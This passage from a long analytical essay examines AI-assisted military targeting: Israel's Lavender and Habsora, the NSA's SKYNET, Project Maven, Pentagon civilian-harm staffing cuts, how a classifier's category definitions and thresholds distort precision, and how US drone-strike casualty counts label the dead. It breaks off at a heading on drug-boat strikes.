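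The Israeli military said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that these tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. But intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that officers spent only seconds on each person Lavender had flagged, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, according to Fortune (2024). International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* adds, from the same reporting, that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. If they are right, the check could catch a woman misidentified as a man, but it could not distinguish male civilians from male fighters.

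Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the tools need not be immoral if the military employs enough analysts to research every location that Habsora recommends and each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly flagged. Spending an hour on each person would take 100 analysts about nine weeks. An hour may be far too little for a decision to kill someone, but it is much longer than a few seconds.

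*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but finds no indication that anyone corrects the model while it is in use. Without such correction, even diligent analysts may have to reject the same mistake repeatedly.

### What happened to the American civilian-harm staff

In the United States, some of the people who could supply an independent view worked in civilian harm mitigation. The Pentagon adopted an action plan for this work in 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, the plan put specialist teams in the military's commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One of the plan's 11 objectives was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive bias. For this, the Army reopened a school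 for "red teams", groups that look for other explanations and challenge a plan from outside, and the Joint Special Operations Command added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, the specialists sometimes also acted as a red team and objected to strikes.

Most of this staff has been cut. Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping one small office in Washington and abolishing the program. Nine chose the 65% cut, which would have preserved the most, and two refused all three options. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that eliminating or scaling back the work would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut more than the commanders wanted.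 By ProPublica's count, the program shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command kept one of its 16 staff. The Intercept (2026) reports that the center itself went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents.

Two statutes still require the Pentagon to run the center and to have a civilian-casualty policy that meets set criteria. The policy dates from December 2023. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the department may be failing to comply because it lacks the people and tools. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagrees, arguing that the department meets its obligations because it has named a senior official for the subject and the center still has full-time staff. He expects a review of the policy to finish by the end of 2026.

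In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff. Hegseth had not approved the proposal when Fadel and Bowman reported on it on August 31. The plan would let regional commands rebuild their teams, which could restore some scrutiny before strikes. But according to ProPublica's summary of Colby's memo, the tasks he mentioned were investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed, all of which come after a strike.

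In ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, the Pentagon says it builds civilian protection into all phases of planning. The cuts did not abolish vetting, legal review or the commander's approval. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports a defense official's claim that Maven Smart System provides a "better layer of protection". Software may well notice things that a tired analyst misses. But Maven also produces labels, and using it to reread the same imagery would not check those labels independently.

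### Do officers defer to the machine?

Critics of these procedures often assume that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal scholars have repeated this claim until it sounds like established fact, mostly without testing it. The claim rests on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Shereshevsky points out that researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which people making high-risk decisions are reluctant to rely on a machine. Officers deciding whether to kill someone may be reluctant for the same reason.

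The Australian Army Research Centre similarly criticises both optimists and pessimists for assuming that soldiers will pay attention to decision-support tools and not considering that the tools might have little effect. Shereshevsky does have some evidence from an experiment he ran with two colleagues on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). It found aversion and no automation bias, though he cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

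High stakes do not guarantee caution, however. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that excessive trust in automated systems has already harmed users and bystanders, with harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Distrust of machines does not ensure that labels are checked well either. An officer who distrusts every machine nomination will reject good labels along with bad ones, and may still accept the word "operative" from the analyst who passes it on.

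Shereshevsky raises a separate, theoretical worry that even if every label is correct and every strike lawful, software can remove a practical limit on destruction by supplying far more targets than people could find before. In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and a machine generates 50 in a day. At that rate, reviewers would need about 180 times as many hours to give each file the same attention. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* is more hopeful that software could take over technical details and leave people more time for legal compliance. Whether they get that time depends on how commanders use the hours saved.

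### The records that would settle it

Existing inquiries mostly examine whether staff followed the steps. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026), the Pentagon's watchdog is examining whether the boat strikes went through the six phases of the targeting cycle. Such a review can establish that a lawyer signed a file, but not necessarily that the lawyer saw more than the summary. Even compliance can be hard to prove. In 2021 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that Central Command had followed doctrine in its targeting before strikes, but that its civilian casualty records were too incomplete for it to show that its subordinate commands had followed policy.

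Access logs would reveal more, because they could show which videos and source reports each reviewer opened before signing, and for how long. The file's history should also preserve the original label and every later change, along with the evidence that prompted each change.

Rejection rates would help if investigators could compare them with the model's scores. Of 100 people with a calibrated score of 0.70, about 30 are not operatives. If reviewers approve 98 of the 100, at least about 28 approvals are wrong, however carefully the reviewers seem to have followed the procedure. A very low rejection rate would be reassuring only if the scores were very high and someone had confirmed their accuracy.

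An army could also run a blind test in which some analysts classify a sample of people from the raw material alone, while others see the machine's label first. If the analysts who see the label agree with it far more often, including when it is wrong, they are not checking it independently. The army would need to know the correct answer for each case reliably, perhaps by choosing people whose role was later confirmed.

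Little about this training and procedure is public. The IDF gives no rejection rates in its account. US Southern Command paused its boat strikes in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures, and then revised its guidance to improve positive identification of vessels. When The Daily Beast asked what had changed, the command declined to give details, citing operational security (*Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*).

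## The case that the fault lies in how the category is defined

A reviewer can confirm everything in a nomination and still approve the death of a civilian. Suppose an armed group also runs a government, and the army fighting it counts anyone on the group's payroll as an "operative". A model nominates a health ministry ambulance driver. An analyst confirms that the phone is his, the payslip is real, and he fits the definition. A more cautious summary, such as "3 in 10 chance he is not an operative", would not help the driver much, because it relies on the same definition.

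On this view, the decisive choices come when people decide what the software should look for, before any nomination. Human Rights Watch (2024) worries that Israel may have trained targeting software on its broad official definitions of terrorism, though it does not claim to know this. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. Human Rights Watch researcher Zach Campbell, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, thinks the technology is a problem but stresses that how armies use it depends on "human decisions".

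### How a classifier acquires its category

Developers of a classifier start with a written definition of the positive class, the set of cases that count as hits. Where a movement also employs teachers and police officers, "affiliated with the movement" covers far more people than "member of the armed wing", though the two phrases may sound alike. An Israeli officer interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) wondered whether an "operative" included someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who left it years ago.

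Developers train the model on records of people whom somebody has already put in the class, not on the definition. The model searches those records for patterns that set these people apart from the rest of the population. If the definition covers only fighters but the examples include firefighters, the model will learn to find both.

Annotators, the people who sort the examples, have to decide the doubtful cases. Two annotators may disagree about whether the group's accountant is a member, and a project can resolve this by giving them a common rule. But if the rule counts everyone on the payroll as a member, the annotators will agree with each other and still misclassify the accountant.

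Most classifiers then produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person gets the label. An Israeli officer known as Colonel Yoav, who headed data science and artificial intelligence at the signals-intelligence unit 8200, said in 2023 that his team ranked the results, set thresholds and used intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that militaries can use thresholds to widen the set of people who count as targets while the process still looks like neutral mathematics. He also cites Yoav's remark that the software ran into many "edge cases" during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza and that his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days. Downey suspects that the updates added borderline people to the target list, but the remark is equally consistent with updates that removed them.

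### What a wider class does to the numbers

If a population of 1,000,000 men includes 20,000 fighters, a model that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else will flag 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other men. Its precision, the share of flagged men who are fighters, is 18,000 out of 27,800, or about 65%.

The base rate, meaning the share of fighters in the population, explains why the result is worse than many people expect from a model that wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred. There are 49 times as many other men as fighters, so even a small error rate among them produces thousands of false positives. With only 2,000 fighters in the same population, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 15%. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because the model classifies 98.8% of the men correctly, but a model that never flagged anybody would still classify 98% correctly.

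Suppose the developers add 20,000 civil employees of the armed group to the positive class. The model again finds 90% of the class and wrongly flags 1% of the people outside it.

| | Class of fighters only | Class of fighters and civil employees |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the class | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Class members flagged | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Other men flagged | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| All men flagged | 27,800 | 45,600 |
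| Measured precision | 65% | 79% |
| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 65% | 39% |

Precision on the developers' own test has risen from 65% to 79%, but the model finds no more fighters than before, and the number of flagged men who are not fighters has risen from 9,800 to 27,600. An auditor who checked a sample of flagged men against the class would miss the problem, because each civil employee would count as a correct answer.

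Lowering the threshold can do similar damage. Suppose the first model, whose class includes only fighters, now flags 95% of fighters and 3% of other men. Fighters are again 39% of those flagged, but this time measured precision also falls to 39%, and an honest check of a sample would reveal the drop.

The example assumes that the error rate among other men stays at 1% under the wider class, which may be too low. A model that has learned what a civil employee's phone records look like may flag more ordinary civilians, since their records look similar. If the error rate doubled to 2%, measured precision would drop back to 65%, the same as for the original model, but only 33% of those flagged would be fighters. Two armies could then publish the same precision figure even though fighters made up about twice as large a share of the people flagged by one model as by the other.

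The wording of the nomination still matters, though in a different way than critics of euphemism have in mind, because a vague label hides a bad definition from the people most likely to object to it. An officer sees "operative" on the screen whether the person nominated is a fighter or a civil employee. If the label read "fighter or civil employee", the officer would at least know to ask which.

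### Learning from known members and everybody else

An army seldom has a list of confirmed civilians. It has files on some fighters and much thinner records on everyone else, including other fighters. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. If developers train an ordinary classifier by treating everyone without a file as a civilian, it estimates the chance that a person has been labelled a fighter, when they want the chance that the person is one, as *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains.

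Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that a simple correction can turn one into the other. Let x stand for everything the army has recorded about a man. Let y = 1 if he is a fighter and s = 1 if he is on the army's list of known fighters. If the list contains only fighters, then a man's chance of being on it is his chance of being a fighter multiplied by the chance that the army would have listed a fighter like him:

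P(s=1|x) = P(y=1|x) × P(s=1|y=1, x)

Elkan and Noto then assume that the list is a random sample of all fighters, so that a fighter's chance of being on it does not depend on anything in x. The last term becomes a constant, c, which is the share of all fighters whom the army has listed. Dividing by it gives the correction:

P(y=1|x) = P(s=1|x)/c

If the army has files on 4,000 of the 20,000 fighters, c is 0.2. If the model then gives a man a 0.14 chance of being on the list, his chance of being a fighter is 0.14/0.2 = 0.70, the score in the invented record.

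But nobody can count the fighters. If the army thinks there are 16,000, then c is 0.25 and the same man's probability is 0.56. If it thinks there are 25,000, c is 0.16 and his probability is about 0.88. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the training data cannot determine c without further assumptions, because a missing label can mean either that the class is rare or that few of its members have labels. An army can rank people without knowing c, since dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged, but it needs c to put a probability on a nomination.

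Elkan and Noto prefer to estimate c by averaging the model's scores for known members of the class that it did not train on. In a test on artificial data where the true value was 0.2, this gave 0.193 from 20 labelled cases. However, their derivation assumes that the data separate the class cleanly from everything else. Fighters who live with civilians, phone them and lend them handsets would be harder to separate. The known fighters would get lower scores, so the estimate of c would be too low, and dividing by it would overstate every man's probability of being a fighter.

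Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call both assumptions, clean separation and random selection, "very strong". Random selection seems especially doubtful in intelligence work. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, cases are often labelled because they are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. An army knows most about commanders, former prisoners and men who were careless with their phones. A model trained on them will select people who resemble them, so it may miss a recruit who owns no phone and flag a journalist whose job involves calling commanders.

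The correction accounts for missing labels, but it also assumes that the list contains no civilians. If the list includes the same proportion of ambulance drivers as of fighters, dividing by c gives the chance that a man is a fighter or an ambulance driver.

Human Rights Watch regards the method as unfit for identifying lawful targets and thinks it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That phrase is too harsh for the method in general. Elkan and Noto used it to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database, and it outperformed the leading technique of the time. But they could measure how well it worked because researchers had already gone through 4,906 unlabelled records and found the 348 that belonged. To know as much about its own scores, an army would have to investigate a large sample of people with the same care, including people the model had not flagged.

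### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, the Israeli system that links information about people in Gaza, comes from the +972 investigation of April 2024. Its reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such software. By their account, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It learned from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and lists features that might raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, which many people do in a war.

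In February 2023, Colonel Yoav gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning, the method described above. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

According to the officers, the category had widened before the software did anything. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home, even with civilians nearby. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army extended the designation to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. This added tens of thousands of people, too many for analysts to investigate individually. A senior officer, B., admitted that the army did not know who the junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The known members in the training data would therefore have been mostly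 people important enough to track, which makes the random-selection assumption hard to defend.

A source who had worked with the data-science team described a second widening of the category. He said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers and other employees of the Internal Security Ministry in the training data, though he did not consider them militants. He argued that even someone who thought these employees deserved to die should worry, because training on their communications made the system more likely to flag civilians by mistake.

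Lowering the rating threshold widened the category further. B. recalled that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower rating. The number of people marked peaked at 37,000 and varied with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broadest, the system marked police officers and civil defence staff, who in his view did not really endanger soldiers.

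The officers also said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved its general use. With a sample of 300, sampling error would be only three or four percentage points, so the main concern is what "affiliation" meant rather than the size of the sample. +972 also describes the remaining 10% as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing at all, which is correct only if the staff counted nobody outside that wing as affiliated. If they also counted civil employees, the share of fighters was lower than 90%, perhaps much lower.

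A true 90% precision would be demanding. In the worked example, with 20,000 fighters among 1,000,000 men, a model that finds 90% of the fighters can reach 90% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about 2 in every 1,000 other men. That is possible, but it is a fifth of the 1% rate in the example. Taking 10% of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, would probably underestimate how many were there by mistake, because the list was longest when the threshold was low, and precision at a low threshold would normally be worse than the army had measured in its sample.

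Mislabelling a man also put the people around him at risk. Two of the officers claimed that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender had marked. If that is right, the category determined in advance how many of a man's relatives and neighbours the army would accept killing, and the same limit would have applied to the building of an ambulance driver whom the system had mistaken for an operative.

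The officers also described errors that would occur even with a perfect definition. Lavender sometimes flagged a man who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who had acquired a militant's old phone. Only independent checking could catch these mistakes.

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and described the system as "simply a database". The denial is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk, unless the tool he described was no longer in use. The military's rule that analysts must verify every target is a better answer to the argument about definitions. Under that rule, a broad category in the software would waste analysts' time but would not put civilians on the list. This would work if analysts had the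 time to apply the legal definition to each person and did so, which the officers deny.

A different Israeli database, which people sometimes confuse with Lavender, became public in 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that military intelligence kept a list of 47,653 Palestinians whom it considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it believed about 8,900 of them were dead, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. The list reportedly relied on the groups' own internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military’s own data indicates civilian death rate of 83% in Gaza* cites a total of about 53,000 deaths in the war. If the 8,900 named fighters were the only combatants killed, roughly five in six of the dead would be civilians. The military did not dispute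 that the database exists, according to Newser's *5 of 6 people killed in Gaza are civilians, Israeli data suggests*.

The calculation counts each of the dead as a civilian unless the army had identified them by name as a fighter, so its result will be too high if many fighters died unidentified. It also cannot serve as an error rate for Lavender, because most of the dead may have been bystanders or victims of strikes in which Lavender played no part. Comparing the two lists name by name would be much more useful. If Lavender's 37,000 included many people who do not appear among the 47,653, that would be evidence from the army's own files that the category had been too wide. Nobody has published such a comparison, and outsiders have few names to work with. According to a United Nations report that Downey cites, by 25 April 2024 the Israeli military had named only 75 of the people it had deliberately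 targeted and killed.

### SKYNET

The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, had tried something similar in Pakistan. Edward Snowden leaked slides about the program, called SKYNET, and The Intercept published them in May 2015. The agency wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers. It knew of only a handful, so it trained a model on their phone records and searched the records of about 55 million other phones for similar patterns of travel and calling.

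According to the slides, the best version of the model missed half of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008% of other phones, or about 4,400 out of 55 million. For even half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the model would also have to flag 4,400 couriers. Since it missed half of them, there would have to be 8,800 couriers in Pakistan. The slides give no estimate of how many there were.

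Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in an interview for a February 2016 Ars Technica article. He thought there were very few known couriers to learn from, and that the agency's estimate would be "ridiculously optimistic" if it had tested the model on the same records it used for training. Ars Technica reported that the agency trained the model on six couriers and tested whether it could find a seventh. That would answer Ball's objection about reusing records but not the one about the small number of couriers, because with seven cases, finding or missing one courier shifts the result by 14 percentage points.

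One slide shows how the choice of examples can define a category by accident. It attributes a high-scoring phone to Ahmad Zaidan, who was then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied it. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and travelled to meet militants for his work, so his phone may well have moved around the country much as a courier's would. The agency was looking for couriers, but its examples defined a positive class closer to "people who travel and make calls like a courier", which Zaidan may have fit.

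The title of the Ars Technica article suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. The slides do not support this. They describe a way of finding phones that deserve an analyst's attention, and nobody has publicly shown that a SKYNET score led to a strike. The fear was reasonable, since Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, had acknowledged in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was describing American practice in general. SKYNET is still evidence of how easily such a category goes wrong.

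### Maven's detectors and the Barisha strike

Criticism of one military system does not always apply to another, as Wood and colleagues insist, and Project Maven's detectors are an example. Lavender and SKYNET sort people by membership or role, which a camera cannot record, while Maven's computer vision marks objects in images. When the project began in 2017, the Pentagon announced that it would start with 38 classes of object, and users later added classes such as artillery and radars. An annotator can confirm that a picture shows a lorry, so the definition and the training examples are much easier to check.

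*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the software as able to recognise "enemy personnel and vehicles". A detector might learn to recognise a uniform or a type of tank that only one side uses, but it cannot tell from above whether an ordinary van belongs to a fighter or a farm worker, so somebody has to add the "enemy" part of the category afterwards.

Shabibi's account of a strike in Syria in October 2019 illustrates the gap. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound, and the people watching missed the men's vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The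 third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that the friends had bought coffee on the way and were having fun. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

If this account is right, the software correctly categorized the target as a vehicle. People made the disputed judgment that the men inside were a threat, during a dangerous raid and presumably in very little time. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

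Barisha therefore gives little support to the idea that a badly defined class caused the deaths, but it does suggest that a correct, harmless-sounding label can matter. If the software had also missed the vehicle, the commander might never have had to decide about it. A detection in the middle of a raid, near the most wanted man in the world, also suggests danger in a way that the word "vehicle" alone does not.

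### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Shabibi also tried to find out whether Maven had made American strikes more or less harmful. He chose Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. The developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so the models should have been suited to the terrain. Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than wars that attracted more attention, such as those in Iraq and Syria.

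*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) appeared in The Intercept and on the website of Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It claims that civilian harm increased after Maven's arrival, and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates maintain. The two claims need different amounts of evidence, and neither proves that Maven caused the increase, though the headline alone could easily give that impression.

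Changes other than the software could also have raised the toll in Somalia. The most important came earlier in 2017, when the Trump administration made strikes easier to approve. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, recounts that the administration moved approval away from the White House, let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes and reduced how certain they had to be about civilian casualties. A comparison with 2016 would therefore combine the effect of these rules with any effect of Maven.

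The new rules also meant more strikes. The United States carried out 219 in Somalia during Trump's first term, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Twice as many strikes would probably kill about twice as many civilians even if accuracy stayed the same, so deaths per strike are a better measure than total deaths. Timing and location matter too. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study of Airwars data from four countries in which attacks at night produced the largest share of civilian casualties. Both targets and their families are easier to find at home at night.

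The mix of enemies also changed, but this probably explains little. The United States first struck the Islamic State in Somalia on November 3, 2017, a month before Maven arrived. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts only 15 strikes on the group between that date and January 2025, compared with at least 213 on al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda branch that the United States had been fighting for years.

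Al Jazeera reports that US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths over its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170 in 103 suspected incidents. Six deaths are too few to show a trend. The Airwars figures might show one, but they depend on local reports, which may have become more complete as the campaign attracted attention.

A record of which strikes used a Maven detection would do most to answer the question, but the Pentagon keeps that classified. Without it, a before-and-after comparison counts every strike from December 2017 onwards as involving Maven. Comparing Somalia with Yemen might partly make up for this. Downey quotes the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's observation that in 2017 the administration exempted parts of both countries from earlier rules meant to protect civilians. If American forces in Yemen did not yet have Maven, a larger rise in deaths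 per strike in Somalia than in Yemen would be harder to attribute to the exemptions alone. It would still not show whether the detectors' classes were at fault, since the same rise could come from commanders who saw more vehicles and assumed the worst about them.

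## Labels assigned by default or never rechecked in US strikes

The three views differ on whether a label records a finding or substitutes for one. Where training and procedure work, an analyst writes "operative" after learning something about a man. Critics suspect that officers often accept the word and learn nothing further. Leaks, official releases and investigations of American strikes give some idea of what officials knew when they applied a label, which allows a partial test.

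Officials can help cause a death by applying a label before a strike, and if they apply it afterwards, when they count the dead, it can conceal a mistake and make another more likely. As far as anyone has shown, people chose the targets in Pakistan, Afghanistan and the Caribbean, so those campaigns are relevant to machine nominations only by analogy. Software did help select targets before the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.

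### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the target is but act on a "signature", a pattern of behaviour that they associate with militants, such as training at a suspected camp. Officials use the term "personality strike" when the attackers believe they know who the target is. The CIA began to use signature strikes widely in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008 and continued under President Barack Obama. The full list of signatures remains secret.

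A signature can be good evidence, since a man firing a rocket is taking part in hostilities whoever he is. In a 2013 article, *"One Hell of a Killing Machine"*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined the signatures that had become public and asked which of them would justify an attack under the law of armed conflict. He accepted transporting weapons, for example, but rejected being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, a description a man can meet without doing anything.

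Officials argued about the same point in private. In the May 2012 New York Times article *Secret "Kill List" Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax. They joked that the agency would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers. Becker and Shane relied on unnamed officials for these remarks.

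Two strikes suggest how far a pattern can mislead. On 17 March 2011 a drone killed around 40 people at an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, in North Waziristan. Residents and Pakistani officials said tribal elders had gathered, with a few Taliban present, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials, speaking anonymously, maintained that the dead were militants. Many men in that district carry rifles, so either kind of meeting would have looked much the same from the air.

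In January 2015 the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border after what the White House described as hundreds of hours of surveillance. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom the agency did not know were there. The label "al-Qaeda compound" was correct, but neither it nor the long aerial surveillance established who was inside.

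### How officials counted the dead

In their best-known finding, Becker and Shane wrote that Obama had embraced a method of classifying people after a strike that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence later proved them innocent. Their sources, several administration officials, were again unnamed. Officials who defended the method called it simple logic, because people with a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably up to no good.

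Presuming that an unidentified man was a combatant is a reasonable guess about some of the dead, but a counting rule applies it to all of them. Suppose a strike kills ten men and officials know who only one of them was, a militant commander. If they presume that unidentified men are combatants, they record ten combatants and no civilians. If they presume that unidentified men are civilians, they record one combatant and nine civilians. Only a record of one combatant and nine unknown matches what they know.

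The rule also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. An official who used such records to calculate what share of the people attacked belonged to the enemy would get a figure near 100%, however badly the attackers chose their targets. Only evidence gathered after the strike could lower that figure, and the United States had few people in Pakistan's tribal areas who could gather it. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been a single collateral death for nearly a year, a period that included the Datta Khel strike.

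The US military seems to have kept similar records in Afghanistan. Some of the leaked Drone Papers of 2015 concern Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in the country's north-east between January 2012 and February 2013. Its airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom no more than 35 were "jackpots", or intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. According to The Intercept's anonymous source, men kept that designation unless evidence emerged after their deaths that they were not enemies.

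These figures do not establish that about 165 civilians died. Commanders travel with bodyguards and other fighters who are lawful targets, and some strikes missed the intended target and hit his comrades. The figures come from the leaked slides, but the account of the default rule comes only from the source. If the source described the rule accurately, "enemy" in these records meant little more than that the dead person was male and had not yet been cleared.

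### The 2016 figures and the official denial

On 1 July 2016 the office of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, published totals for deaths in US strikes for the first time. The totals covered 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015 outside "areas of active hostilities", so they excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The office counted 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants killed. By that count, non-combatants made up between 2% and 5% of the dead.

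The accompanying statement responded directly to the 2012 report, saying that males of military age could be non-combatants and that the government did not deem all such men "in the vicinity of a target" to be combatants. A White House fact sheet from May 2013 had used almost the same words.

This statement is compatible with the presumption Becker and Shane had described, which made an exception for men whom later intelligence cleared. If officials cleared even a few men, they did not treat *all* of them as combatants, but they could still have presumed that every unidentified man was one. The statement does not explain how officials classified a man about whom they knew nothing. Its definition of non-combatant also excluded anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense", a wider group than the members of an enemy force.

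However, the 2012 report may have described an informal habit, or a practice that the government had dropped before it wrote the denial. Clapper's office also had intelligence that outside groups lacked, and it warned that militants spread false reports of civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit news organisation, had counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period. Its lowest figure is more than three times the government's highest. Without a list of strikes, outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from secret evidence and how much from a presumption. In March 2019, President Donald Trump revoked the order that had required annual figures.

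### Four databases, one drone war

Outside researchers have had to make the same choice about unidentified men, and their choices are easier to inspect. *Expanded Discussion of Drone Strike Databases from Chapter 3* compares four databases of American strikes in Pakistan. It is an appendix to a book that describes the campaign as relatively discriminate.

| Database | Strikes | Civilians killed | Unknown | Militants per civilian, unknown counted as civilian | Militants per civilian, unknown left out |
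|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New America Foundation | 414 | 245–303 | 211–328 | 4.6 | about 9 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 430 | 424–969 | No such category | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| UMass DRONE | 452 | 179 | 486 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| Long War Journal (to May 2017) | 392 | 158 | None given | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The UMass row covers the same strikes and deaths in both columns, but excluding the 486 people whom nobody could classify raises the ratio from 3.9 to 14.4. A supporter and an opponent of the drone campaign could therefore cite different ratios from the same database, both accurately.

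Definitions account for much of the rest. The Bureau counts anyone whom a newspaper called a "tribesman" as a civilian, along with everyone under eighteen. New America puts tribesmen under "unknown" and sets adulthood at fourteen, so a boy of fifteen whom the Bureau would count as a civilian can be a militant in New America's table. At Uruzgan the crews had disagreed about boys of roughly that age without noticing. The Long War Journal draws heavily on US intelligence sources, and the appendix advises treating its ratio as an upper bound. (The totals it quotes for that database, 2,799 militants and 158 civilians, would in fact give 17.7.)

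A more serious difficulty is that all four projects depend on press reports. A newspaper in Peshawar often got the word "militants" from an unnamed Pakistani or American official. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (2012), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic, tested how much this mattered by re-examining the reports of strikes in 2011. It counted 72 to 155 civilians killed that year, while New America then listed 3 to 9. So a second database that also uses "militant" does not necessarily confirm the first, because both labels may come from the same official.

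### The drug boats

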